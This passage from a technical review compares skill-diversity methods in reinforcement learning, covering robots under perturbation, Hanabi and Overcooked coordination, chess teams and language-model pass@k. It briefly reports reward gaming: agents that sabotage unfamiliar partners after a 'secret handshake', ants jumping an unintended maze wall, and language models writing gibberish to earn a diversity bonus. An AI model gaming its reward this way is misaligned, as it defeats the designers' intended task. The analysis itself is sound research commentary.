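| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 | 385.8 |
| 700 | −1,046.6 | −951.5 | −769.7 | −1,758.8 | −913.9 | 144.2 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 | 44.2 |

A robot that never left its starting point would score −1,500, since it would spend 500 steps 3 metres from the goal. At a force of 100, all five skills still reach the goal fairly easily. At 300, their scores range from −222.7 to −1,238.7, and the skill that was best in training is now second worst. An agent that can switch between skills gains the most at 500. At 900, even the best skill does only a little better than standing still, so switching gains very little. In this run, a choice of skills helped against forces of medium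 strength.

Skill 3 had the lowest score in the unchanged training environment (−133.1) but the best under forces of 500 and 700. Its training score was probably low by chance, since the same skill scored −87.5 under a force of 100 and −79.1 with a low obstacle. The result is weak evidence that SMERL's near-optimality constraint excludes some of the most useful fallbacks.

Switching skills helped less under the other perturbations. With obstacles on the half-cheetah's track, skill 5 was best at every obstacle height. The obstacle evidently did not hurt its performance, since it scored −68.5 at a height of 0.5 and −72.3 on the clear track. This may be because the obstacle was only 0.001 metres from the robot's starting position, according to the appendix. On the walker, skill 1 was best in training, with a score of 894.2. At an obstacle height of 0.4, it scored 500.4 and skill 4 scored 613.5,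 so switching gained 113. Skill 1 remained the best under forces of up to 50, while skill 2 fell from 854.6 to 19.4.

These scores confirm that the skills respond differently to the same perturbation, and that training return is a poor predictor of which skill will still perform well. They don't show that the discriminator reward caused these differences, because Kumar and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for policies trained without it.

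### Controls for the number of policies

The researchers did, however, compare SMERL's overall results with those of five policies trained by soft actor-critic on the task reward alone. These five had different labels but no incentive to behave differently, and they went through the same trials. They did better than a single policy in eight of the nine combinations of robot and perturbation, all except the half-cheetah with an obstacle. SMERL did as well as or better than the five plain policies in all nine. If we take the averages at face value, part of SMERL's advantage over a single policy comes from having five policies and part from their diversity.

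SMERL's threshold seems to help, but not in every test. A second control, which added the discriminator reward to the task reward without the threshold, did worse than SMERL or about the same in most tests. It did better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed, and somewhat better when the walker met an obstacle.

Kumar and colleagues chose both SMERL's settings and the weight of the plain sum by testing the half-cheetah with an obstacle. In further runs, each with a single seed, both methods were sensitive to these choices, and SMERL was more sensitive to them when tested with obstacles than with forces. Someone who doesn't know what change to expect would have to choose the settings without such a test.

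Zahavy and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested DOMiNO. They chose each method's settings based on its return and diversity in the unchanged environment, and treated the perturbed environments as unseen. Their simulated two-legged robot had learned to walk or to stand. Four of the five perturbations came from a published collection of tests that alter a robot's body or physics. In the fifth, the first two joints stopped responding for a fixed time every 50 steps.

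DOMiNO's experiment was larger than SMERL's. Each set had ten policies, and the agent tried each one for ten episodes, then ran the best for 40 more. Zahavy and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. The selected policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task when perturbations were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large.

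A ratio can make a small difference look large. If a robot that used to earn 900 now earns 100 with a single policy and 200 with the best of ten, the ratio is 2, although both scores are far below 900. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also plotted the returns themselves. Every method lost reward as the perturbations grew, but DOMiNO lost it more slowly than the others.

The most informative control was a set of ten policies that all maximised the task reward. After the trials, it performed about as well as a single policy. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that training on the task reward produces the same policy ten times. So in this experiment, having ten policies gave almost no benefit by itself, and DOMiNO's gain came from making them different.

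This conflicts with SMERL's results, in which five plain policies usually beat one. The plain policies in the SMERL experiment may have varied more by chance, which would give the agent something to choose from. The two experiments also used different simulators and different rules for ending an episode. But the SMERL comparison used only three seeds, so the advantage of five plain policies over one may be smaller than the averages suggest. Having more policies probably helps only if they still differ after training, and how much they differ may depend on the algorithm and the task.

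DOMiNO's 100 trials would be a lot to run on a physical robot. Zahavy and colleagues repeated the selection with different numbers of trials and found that the benefit levelled off early. About 30 trials in total, or three per policy, were enough to beat the single policy.

They also tested SMERL's threshold with DOMiNO's distance reward in place of the discriminator. With a weight of 0.5, chosen in the unchanged environment, this version had difficulty matching DOMiNO across all the tests. With a weight of 1, it did about as well. A fixed weighted sum of the task and distance rewards did worse than either method over a wide range of weights. None of these methods used a discriminator, so the experiment supports diversity in general but doesn't show whether a discriminator would have produced the same gain.

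### Altered bodies and rough ground

Zahavy and colleagues also tested a simpler two-legged robot, which trained only on flat ground. They randomly changed the width and length of each part of its legs by up to 35%. In separate tests, they added stumps, pits or stairs to the ground. For each type and strength of change, they drew 30 random versions and used ten episodes to choose a policy and 30 to measure its return. They trained ten agents independently.

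Returns fell gradually as the robot's proportions moved further from normal, and DOMiNO's fell less than the single policy's. Obstacles reduced returns more abruptly. Diversity helped with stumps and pits, though returns still dropped a lot, and made no clear difference on stairs.

These results fit the premises in the previous section reasonably well. One of several gaits learned on normal legs may still work on slightly longer ones. Climbing stairs may require movements that would waste effort on flat ground, so a robot has no reason to learn them there, even with a reward for diverse behaviour.

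### Discriminators and archives

Quality-diversity archives might work better under changed conditions because they also keep policies that did poorly in training, and one of these may suit the new conditions. Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) compared four quality-diversity algorithms with four methods that use mutual information in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*.

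Two of the four mutual-information methods used the DIAYN reward, one with SMERL's threshold and the other by adding it directly to the task reward. The other two used the DADS reward, which comes from a network that predicts the next state, in the same two ways. These methods were compared with MAP-Elites, PGA-MAP-Elites (which also uses gradients), and two algorithms that work out their own behaviour descriptors, AURORA and PGA-AURORA. AURORA compresses recorded trajectories into a few numbers and uses them as the descriptor. PGA-AURORA adds gradients to this method.

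Every method trained for two hours on the same type of graphics card. But because archives of policies are easy to simulate in parallel, equal time meant very different amounts of experience:

| Method | Environment steps | Policies at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN reward, with threshold or added | 10 million | 5 |
| DADS reward, with threshold or added | 8.5 million | 5 |
| PGA-AURORA | 110 million | up to 1,024 |
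| PGA-MAP-Elites | 180 million | up to 1,024 |
| AURORA | 1.2 billion | up to 1,024 |
| MAP-Elites | 1.6 billion | up to 1,024 |

The quality-diversity algorithms thus had between 11 and almost 190 times as many steps. Chalumeau and colleagues defend the equal time limit by arguing that many applications have simulators. On a physical robot, the number of steps would matter more.

The tests changed conditions for the ant, the half-cheetah and the walker in two ways. The first varied gravity over 20 values, the lowest a quarter of normal. It follows a test by Gaya and colleagues (2021) but covers a wider range. The second multiplied the motor strength of a whole leg by a factor between 0 and 4.5. At 0 the leg has no power, and at 4.5 it swings much faster than it did in training. Every method was trained with five seeds.

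Chalumeau and colleagues ran each skill 100 times in the changed environment, without retraining the agent, and picked the skill with the highest median return. They call this "few-shot" adaptation, but the term refers only to the lack of retraining. The procedure takes 500 episodes for a method with five skills and 102,400 for a full archive. With 100 episodes per skill, luck should have little influence on the choice, but the protocol assumes that running this many episodes is feasible.

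When gravity or motor strength changed by less than 50%, the two gradient-based archives did about as well as the mutual-information methods. MAP-Elites and AURORA, which search without gradients, did worse on all three robots.

Under the largest changes tested, a quality-diversity algorithm performed best in ten of 12 cases, which covered three robots, two kinds of change and both ends of each range. With gravity at a quarter of normal, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its return, while the mutual-information methods lost at least 60%.

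Some of this difference may come from the larger choice of policies. In the invented example at the start of this section, going from five policies to 1,000 raised the best score by about two standard deviations, although the policies were no better on average. That calculation doesn't carry over directly, because many policies in an archive do badly at the task and are not random draws from one distribution. But a comparison between five policies and 1,024 can produce a large gap even if both methods are equally good at finding useful behaviour.

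The difference in the number of skills tested is also somewhat uncertain. To measure diversity during training, Chalumeau and colleagues stored earlier versions of the five skills in a separate archive of the same size as the other archives. In the adaptation test they tried all the "learned skills" of each method, which could mean only the five final skills or also the stored versions.

Chalumeau and colleagues also suggest that the archives may have succeeded because they contained one-footed and other lopsided gaits, which the mutual-information methods did not find. Such gaits are slow on a healthy robot but may be useful when a leg fails. The descriptor used in MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites directly encouraged the search for these gaits, since it recorded how long each foot touched the ground. Chalumeau and colleagues took this descriptor from a 2015 experiment in which Cully and colleagues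 used it to help robots adapt to damaged legs. But PGA-AURORA did nearly as well without it, so a well-chosen descriptor does not fully explain the archives' success.

The ant results show why relative losses need to be read together with returns. MAP-Elites lost at most 20% of its return across all gravity values tested, while most other methods lost at least 70% in the most extreme conditions. But before the change, the best MAP-Elites policy on the ant scored about 425, compared with 1,710 for SMERL with the DIAYN reward. A 20% loss would leave MAP-Elites with about 340, which is still less than the 513 SMERL would have after a 70% loss.

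### When near-optimal skills are too similar

SMERL's constraint should be a disadvantage when the change is so large that every policy suited to it would have done badly in training. Results from the same benchmark support this. On the ant, SMERL with the DIAYN reward clearly outperformed the plain sum when the leg's motor strength was within 25% of normal. When the strength differed by more than 60%, the plain sum did better if the leg was too weak and about equally well if it was too strong. Changing gravity had a similar effect. The sum lets a skill give up more of its task reward to become distinguishable, which lowers return under ordinary conditions but gives the robot less conventional gaits.

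A test with hurdles gave a similar result. Chalumeau and colleagues placed a hurdle every 3 metres on the half-cheetah's track and trained a controller to choose a skill every ten steps. Because the controller trained for 200 million steps on the new track, this test measures return after retraining rather than few-shot robustness. The robot jumped several hurdles in a row only with skills learned with PGA-MAP-Elites or with the DIAYN reward added to the task reward. With SMERL's skills, it did not learn to clear the hurdles. The two successful methods performed about equally well, which suggests that a discriminator can produce useful variety with far fewer policies than PGA-MAP-Elites.

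In another test, Chalumeau and colleagues trained an ant in a maze and then moved the goal to ten new positions, which changes the reward but not the dynamics. The gradient-based archives only matched the plain sums here, although they had done better under altered gravity and motor strength. During training, all four mutual-information methods had learned to jump over a wall of the maze, which the designers had not intended. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a diversity reward did not discover this. Jumping the wall is a good way to reach the original goal but may be of little use once the goal has moved.

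### A taller box in the way

A test with Solo12, a simulated four-legged robot, closely resembles the forest example from the previous section. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023) placed a box between the robot and a target 3 metres away. The robot could climb over the box or walk round it on either side.

The robot learned from recordings and did not practise by itself. One dataset came from a skilled policy that used all three routes, and a larger one from policies at various stages of training. In both, the box was 0.2 metres high. The method, Diverse Offline Imitation, rewards each skill for resembling the expert and for being recognisable to a discriminator:

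$$r = (1-m)\,\frac{\log\big(N q(z \mid s)\big)}{N} + m \log \eta(s,a)$$

$N$ is the number of skills, and $\eta(s,a)$ is the ratio of how often a given state and action occur in the imitated expert's behaviour to how often they occur in the recorded data. The discriminator received only the robot's linear and angular velocities. The method can adjust the weight $m$ automatically to keep each skill close enough to the expert, much as in DOMiNO, but Vlastelica and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 for this test. With three skills, the discriminator part of the reward is then at most $0.5 \times \ln 3 / 3 \approx 0.18$ per step.

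One test compared the three skills with a single policy that only imitated the expert, using boxes from 0.1 to 0.6 metres high and 60 random starting states for each. The single policy tended to climb. With boxes 0.3 metres or higher, it mostly got stuck in front, even though its training data included routes round the sides. Two of the three skills had learned to go round, and the one that kept to the left was the most reliable. The third still tried to climb and ended up in front of the tallest box.

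This is a clear case of a fallback that was available in training and became necessary after the change. But the alternative routes were already in the data, because the policies that generated the data had been trained for diversity. The discriminator only had to separate these routes into different skills, which is easier than discovering them. The robot also didn't have to find the right skill by trial and error. Vlastelica and colleagues ran all three skills and note that a user would need a way to select one.

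This test compared three skills with one policy, so it did not control for the number of policies. On a separate walking task, the researchers trained several skills to imitate the expert without a discriminator, and these skills gave nearly the same weight to every piece of data. Three skills trained this way on the box-climbing expert would probably also have been nearly identical, but the walking task had a single expert gait, while the box had three routes.

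The researchers then ran policies from the walking task on a physical Solo12. The robot kept to a given speed while walking with its trunk low, at medium height or high. This shows that distinct skills trained from simulated data can work on a real machine. The researchers ran the box test only in simulation, and they did not damage or obstruct the physical robot to see whether another skill would work instead.

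### Training under varied conditions

Many roboticists take a more direct approach and vary the conditions during training. In domain randomisation, the program draws new values for properties such as friction or mass, so the policy has to work with all of them. In adversarial training, a second agent learns to disturb the first. Both methods produce a single policy that needs no trials after the conditions change.

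Kumar and colleagues compared SMERL with RARL, a method in which an adversary learns to push the robot's torso and feet while the robot learns the task. RARL needed more experience to reach the same return in the unchanged environment, so they gave it five times as many steps as the other methods. It handled forces and motor failures better than a single soft actor-critic policy did. It handled obstacles worse, even though they had used an obstacle test to help choose its settings, as they had for SMERL. The adversary never put anything in the robot's way, so the training may have prepared the robot for pushes without teaching it to get over obstacles.

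SMERL was more consistent than RARL across the three perturbations, but each method had an advantage. RARL had more training and some experience of disturbances, while SMERL had five policies and could try each one after the change. A comparison with five adversarially trained policies, each given one trial, would have been fairer. One could also train a diverse set of policies under disturbances.

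Kumar and colleagues argue that domain randomisation requires the designer to foresee which properties will change, and that the policy may fail if a different one does. Chalumeau and colleagues add that a wide range of conditions makes the task harder to learn and may lower the return under normal ones. Both objections are reasonable, but neither team tested them, and Zahavy and colleagues didn't compare DOMiNO with domain randomisation either. If a designer expects gravity or friction to change, varying it in training is the obvious alternative to a diverse set, and these experiments don't show which would work better.

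Skill diversity and randomised training conditions can also be combined. To help their policies transfer from the simulator to the physical robot, Vlastelica and colleagues generated their walking data with randomised friction, body mass varied by up to half a kilogram either way, noisy sensors and a 15-millisecond motor delay. Since all the skills learned from randomised data, their success on the hardware can't be credited to diversity alone.

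### Three separate gains

A diverse set could do better than a single policy because it contains more policies, because those policies differ more, or because a discriminator found particularly useful differences. Each explanation needs its own comparison. The discriminator's contribution has been studied least directly. It could be isolated by training five skills with SMERL's discriminator reward and five with DOMiNO's distance reward, under the same return threshold and with the same number of trials. The closest comparison so far is with the archives, where the methods differed in training experience and number of policies as well as in how they produced diversity.

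| Possible gain | Comparison needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Having several policies | Several policies trained only on the task, compared with one | Kumar and colleagues: five beat one in eight of nine combinations, with three seeds. Zahavy and colleagues: ten did about as well as one, with 20 seeds. |
| Making them diverse | A diverse set, compared with an equally large set trained only on the task | Kumar and colleagues: SMERL did as well or better in all nine combinations. Zahavy and colleagues: DOMiNO lost less return as perturbations grew. |
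| Using a discriminator to make them diverse | Equally large diverse sets, with and without a discriminator | No matched comparison. DOMiNO gained without a discriminator. Chalumeau and colleagues: archives of up to 1,024 policies were best in ten of 12 extreme cases, against methods that trained five skills. |

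## Tests with teammates, in chess and in language models

In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, from the first move and without retraining. The game itself is unchanged, unlike the physics of a robot with a dead motor, but the agent's old habits may no longer work. The SMERL robots tried each of several skills in the changed environment, whereas an agent with a new partner usually has one policy and one attempt. It therefore needs varied partners during training, which makes the method more like domain randomisation than a set of fallbacks.

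### Private conventions

Most cooperative agents learn by self-play, in which the partner is a copy of the agent. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) explain why agents trained this way fail with new partners in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*. During self-play, the agent determines which situations arise and learns to play well only in those. A new partner is likely to lead it into situations it hasn't learned to play well.

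A guessing game that *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) borrows from earlier work shows how badly agents trained together can do with strangers. Player 1 sees a hidden object, either a cat or a dog. It can leave the game for a reward of 1, send player 2 a 0 or a 1, or lift a curtain to reveal the object, which subtracts 5 from the reward. Player 2 can leave for 0.5 or guess, gaining 10 if right and losing 10 if wrong. Agents trained together soon agree on a code, such as 1 for "cat", and earn 10 every time. But the code is arbitrary, and if half of all agents learn the opposite one, two strangers will average zero. They do best if player 1 lifts the curtain, which reliably earns them 5.

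The usual test bed is Hanabi, a card game in which the players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to stack the cards in order by colour, for a maximum score of 25. Private codes are very useful in Hanabi because they let each hint convey more, but players who rely on them can do badly with a partner who doesn't know the code.

### A discriminator on the partner's side

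Any-Play adapts the DIAYN reward to two players. One player, the specialiser, receives a label $z$ at the start of each game. The other, the accommodator, doesn't. The discriminator is an extra layer on top of the accommodator's own memory, and it guesses the label from what the accommodator has observed. Both players receive

$$r = r_{\text{env}} + \lambda \log q_\phi(z \mid o)$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the game's reward, $o$ is the observation and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. The specialiser therefore learns several recognisable ways to win, and the accommodator learns to recognise them and respond. After training, Lucas and Allen discard the specialiser and test only the accommodator.

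This is a fixed weighted sum without a near-optimality threshold. It also leaves out the constant $-\log p(z)$, which encouraged DIAYN's hopper to stay upright. Without that constant, an agent collects fewer penalties in a shorter game. The effect is probably small in Hanabi, because an agent that ends a game early gives up points.

In the guessing game, Any-Play reached the best result for strangers with exactly four labels, when all pairings of ten independently trained agents were compatible. With two, three, five or six labels, some pairs still failed. Player 1 has four possible actions, and with four labels it uses its action only to signal the label. Its messages then reveal nothing about the object, so player 2 learns to guess only when the curtain is up. The success depended on the number of labels matching the number of actions, and player 2 never learned to adapt to different codes.

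### Hanabi scores within and across algorithms

Researchers usually measure zero-shot coordination by pairing agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. Lucas and Allen object that such agents may share habits that come from the algorithm, so they also paired agents from different algorithms. Their pool contained 128 trained models from nine algorithms, and every pair played 2,500 games, nearly 41 million in all.

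SAD is a self-play method for Hanabi. Its auxiliary task trains the agent to predict information it can't observe. Other-Play shuffles the colours during training so agents can't base a code on a particular colour. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent as if all earlier moves had come from a fixed random policy, so separate runs reach the same final policy.

| Algorithm | With itself | Same algorithm, other runs | Other algorithms | Three plain self-play algorithms |
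|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning has the most striking result. Its agents play almost perfectly with one another but very badly with other agents, because they all learned the same policy and no other agents use it. Any-Play with the auxiliary task scored best in play across algorithms, but it scored lower in self-play than the same method without Any-Play (22.5 against 24.1), as one would expect if the specialiser gave up some points to be recognisable.

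The advantage across algorithms is 1.1 cards over the nearest rivals. The auxiliary task contributes more to the final score than Any-Play does. It raises SAD's score from 7.3 to 13.1 by itself, while Any-Play alone raises it to 10.3. The published standard errors are about 0.01 because so many games were played. But only 12 models represent each version of Any-Play, and another 12 might average somewhat differently.

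The scores also depend on the pool of partners. Of the 104 models that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 92 build on one algorithm, VDN, and 74 of those also use SAD. The two versions of Any-Play count as different algorithms, so each one's score includes games with the other. The last column removes that advantage by using only partners from IQL, VDN and SAD, which nobody designed for play with strangers. Any-Play still leads there, although 7.4 out of 25 is a poor Hanabi score. The table can't show how much of the gain comes from the discriminator, because Any-Play also splits the team into two different roles. A Hanabi run with both roles but no bonus would have separated the two effects.

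None of these partners was human. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) had people who knew Hanabi, but were not experts, play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did well with other runs of its own algorithm and could also play with people. In a later experiment by Siu and colleagues, which Lucas and Allen cite as a motive for their work, players strongly disliked an agent that had excellent scores with other runs of its own algorithm, and preferred one that had not been optimised for such scores. Scores with other agents therefore seem to be an uncertain guide to play with people.

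### Partners who differ in the wrong way

A discriminator can tell two partners apart even when an agent should respond to both in the same way. Suppose an agent and its partner must meet in the same corner of a room. One possible partner walks to the top-left corner along the wall, and another cuts across the floor. They are easy to tell apart, but the agent should go to the top-left corner in both cases. An agent that trains with only these two partners learns nothing about meeting a partner in the bottom-right corner.

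*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) reports this problem in a game of the same kind, where an existing method produced teammates with only superficial differences. The paper's method, BRDiv, looks for teammates whose best responses differ and don't work with the other teammates. Agents trained with these teammates earned more reward with unfamiliar partners, both in this game and in one where players collect objects together.

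One direct way to find such partners, called cross-play minimisation, is to reward agents for doing badly with each other's teammates, but the easiest way for them to do badly is to sabotage the game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents that use their first few moves as a secret handshake and start harming the team if the other player doesn't return it. They score well with their own teammate and badly with others, so the measure counts them as different, even though their strategy in the game may be the same. One remedy is to mix play with an agent's own teammate and play with others during training, so that the agent can't tell from its observations which kind it is in.

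*Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2024) separates three properties of a population of training partners. Each trajectory has some characteristic $X$ that a researcher cares about. Diversity is the entropy of $X$ over the whole population. Specialisation is the negative of the entropy of $X$ within each policy, averaged over policies, so it is highest when $X$ never varies within a policy. Overfitness is the failure rate of the policies when each plays with an "oracle generalist", a partner that can cooperate with many styles of play. A policy that fails even with this partner is likely to depend on a private handshake.

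Their experiment uses a version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, with several recipes to choose from. $X$ is the recipe that a team completes. With four recipes, three invented populations show why diversity is not enough:

| Population | Diversity | Specialisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every partner always cooks recipe 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every partner picks a recipe at random | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
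| Each partner always cooks its own recipe | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

The second and third populations are equally diverse, but only the third forces an agent to learn to support a partner that will make only one recipe. Charakorn and colleagues found that unspecialised or overfit partners produced less robust agents.

Despite its title, this is not an argument against the discriminator reward, because DIAYN's objective already rewards both properties. The sum in the last column is the mutual information between the recipe and the partner's identity, which a discriminator would maximise if it received only the finished recipe. Mutual information does not capture overfitness, because a discriminator can perfectly recognise a saboteur that has a distinctive handshake.

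In *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, cross-play minimisation produced partners that were diverse and specialised but overfit. Mixing the two kinds of play reduced the overfitness but sometimes also reduced specialisation. The paper proposes SpecTRL, which trains a new set of partners alongside the old ones and rewards them for succeeding at the task, so the new partners keep the specialities but have no reason to sabotage. A second version, which also has the new partners copy the old ones' actions directly, removed the overfitness and kept the diversity. Any-Play avoids deliberate sabotage more simply, because the specialiser never gains from a failed game.

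### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly uses Overcooked, and much of it uses no discriminator. A common baseline is Fictitious Co-Play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It trains several self-play agents from different random seeds to get different conventions, and saves copies of each at various stages to get different levels of skill. It then trains a final agent with all of these copies as partners. Lucas and Allen complain that nothing in this procedure ensures diversity, but acknowledge its success with human partners.

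*PopGen* (2026) tested how many different partners an agent needs under a fixed training budget. Every agent trained with a pool of eight partners, which were either copies of one partner or drawn from several distinct ones. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised performance with new partners by 34%. Adding more improved the average only slightly, but still helped with the worst partners. Because the pool size was fixed, the gains came from differences between partners rather than from a larger pool. Several of the robot experiments lacked this control.

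How the partners are produced may matter less. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) compared agents trained with four families of partner, using ten training runs for each type of agent. Partners in one family had human-like cognitive limits. Each comparison used thirty test partners from families that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with cognitively limited partners did about as well as one trained with Fictitious Co-Play partners (a difference of 4.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to 10.0) and one trained with a co-evolving population. It clearly beat only the agent whose partners came from ordinary multi-agent training, by 27.5 points.

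An agent may not need varied partners to learn to cooperate with new ones. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), a single agent trains by self-play on a large range of layouts. Conventions that suit one layout may be useless in the next, so the agent presumably has to learn more general habits of cooperation. On a layout it had never trained on, it coordinated better with new partners than agents trained on one layout, including those trained with a diverse set of partners. The paper concludes that varying the environment is potentially much more effective than varying the partner. This weakens the case for training with varied partners, since a designer can often vary layouts without a discriminator or a population.

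*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines the two. It also measures how much the partners' choices of action differ, both on average across the population and between the two most similar partners, because a high average can hide near-duplicates. Its population of eight was about as diverse on average as a Fictitious Co-Play population, and its two most similar partners differed slightly more than those in the Fictitious Co-Play population.

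Even a high score between separate runs is ambiguous. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that a large entropy bonus often made self-play agents converge on one strategy. They then scored well with each other for much the same reason as the Off-Belief agents in Hanabi. On two harder Overcooked layouts that allow several solutions, self-play agents scored very low with agents from other runs even with a large bonus, while agents trained with the paper's adversarial diversity method scored much higher.

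### A team of chess players

The chess tests, like the robot tests, put a set of different policies in a new situation together. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) started from AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing itself and chooses moves by searching ahead. They added a latent variable to its network so that one network could represent a team of players. The diversity reward is based on DOMiNO's distance reward, so this also tests diversity without a discriminator.

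The puzzles change the starting position but not the rules of chess, and some begin from positions that would hardly ever come up in ordinary play. The diverse team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero did, including positions that Roger Penrose devised to defeat chess computers. It also did better than a more homogeneous team, which suggests that the gain did not come only from having more players.

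Solving a puzzle as a group is easier than playing a game, because a team in a game has to commit to one move. The players specialised in different openings. When the program chose a player for each opening by comparing how promising each player's plans looked in its search, the team gained 50 Elo points over AlphaZero, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%, with draws counting as half.

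This gain depends on choosing the right player from the team of specialists. The choice is unusually easy in chess, because the program knows the rules exactly and can try out each player's plan in its search before making a move. A robot with a damaged leg has no such simulator of its new body, so it has to test behaviours physically and risk falling.

### Several attempts at one problem

Language models can also make several attempts at a problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

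$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.4$ and five attempts this gives 0.92. If the model repeats its first answer every time, pass@5 stays at 0.4.

Reinforcement learning tends to push models towards such repetition. For problems with checkable answers, a common method called GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained this way eventually solved fewer of their training questions than the original model did with the same number of samples. As the model settled on answers to questions it could solve, it also produced fewer different answers to questions it could not solve.

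Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, try to prevent this with a label. The prompt begins with a strategy number $z$ from 1 to $N$, and the model gets a bonus for text that fits its number better than the others. For an answer $\tau$ to question $x$, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ (words or pieces of words), the bonus is

$$r_{\text{TMI}}(\tau) = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}$$

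where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Suppose a token has probability 0.6 under the correct one of five labels and 0.1 under each of the others. The average is 0.2, so the token earns $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The model's own probabilities do the work of the discriminator. By Bayes' rule, an observer who saw only this token, and considered all five labels equally likely beforehand, would put 60% on the correct one, and $\ln(0.6/0.2)$ is the DIAYN reward for that guess.

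Shah and colleagues describe the average bonus as an estimate of the mutual information between label and answer, but it can be much larger, because the formula treats the labels as equally likely again at every token, even when the earlier text has made the label clear. Ten tokens like the one above would earn 11.0, while the mutual information between an answer and five labels is at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. In one of the Qwen runs below, the bonus averaged 8.05 near the end of training. So unlike DIAYN's reward, this one doesn't level off once the strategies are recognisable, and a model can keep increasing it by making every token more specific to its label.

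The full reward adds this bonus, with weight $\alpha_1$, to the reward for a correct answer. It may also include a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

In a toy problem, a small network received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Without the bonus, it ended up with one fixed strategy, and pass@1 and pass@5 were both 0.793. With the bonus, it used different arithmetic operations for different labels, and pass@5 rose to 0.897 while pass@1 fell to 0.390. With a KL penalty instead of the bonus, a network from the same starting point did better on both measures, reaching 0.908 on pass@1 and 0.940 on pass@5. Adding the bonus to the penalty helped a weaker starting network and slightly hurt this stronger one.

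### Three models on GSM8K

The main test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Shah and colleagues trained three open models on 2,000 problems with five labels and tested them on 500 others. They tried several settings and kept the runs in which training had worked. Each number below is the pass@5 of one such run:

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness reward and bonus |
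|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | 86.0% | 87.2%, 89.8% | 91.2%, 91.6%, 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1–8B | 90.4% | 87.6%, 93.2% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

The reported mean gain of about 3% for Qwen and Llama compares the average of the runs with the bonus to the average of those without. Qwen gained 3.4 percentage points, and every run with the bonus beat every run without it. Llama gained 3.6 points, but this depends on a single run. Llama's best run with the bonus beat its best run without it by only 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500.

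The third model's pass@5 fell almost ten points below its starting value, and it tended to repeat a word or phrase endlessly. Shah and colleagues suspect that the model is too small, or that its earlier training had left it with too few ways of answering. Failures were common elsewhere too. Five of the 12 runs with the bonus met the criteria for inclusion, compared with five of nine without it. Often the model wrote a different kind of gibberish for each strategy, which was the easiest way to make them distinguishable.

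Pass@5 also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. Tests can do this for a program, but a pupil with a word problem has no such check. A substitute is to take a vote, which succeeds if the correct answer is the most common one. On this measure, Qwen scored about 75% with the bonus, up from 66.4% in the best ordinary run. Llama scored 81.6% with the bonus, which is about the same as its 81.8% before any training and below the 87.8% of its best ordinary run.

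### What the strategies differ in

The labels did produce recognisable styles. One Llama model gave clean step-by-step solutions under label 2, restated the problem under label 3 and wrote at great length under label 4. A Qwen model answered in Spanish, Chinese or something like program code, depending on the label. These are large differences in wording, but a model can make the same reasoning error in Spanish as in English.

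A theorem in the same paper links pass@k to mutual information. If a model solves a problem half the time, two independent attempts succeed with probability 0.75. Trying two strategies once each, with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, keeps the same average but raises this to $1 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.84$. The gain comes from the difference between the two probabilities, so the proof assumes that strategies with different text also have different chances of success. But switching to another language could change nearly every token without changing the chance of success.

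Shah and colleagues noticed that token-level differences are often just formatting or paraphrase. They tried a second bonus based on the meaning of the whole answer, but it made training unstable. Raising the number of labels to ten or twenty did not improve pass@k, perhaps because a grade-school problem has only one or two natural solutions.

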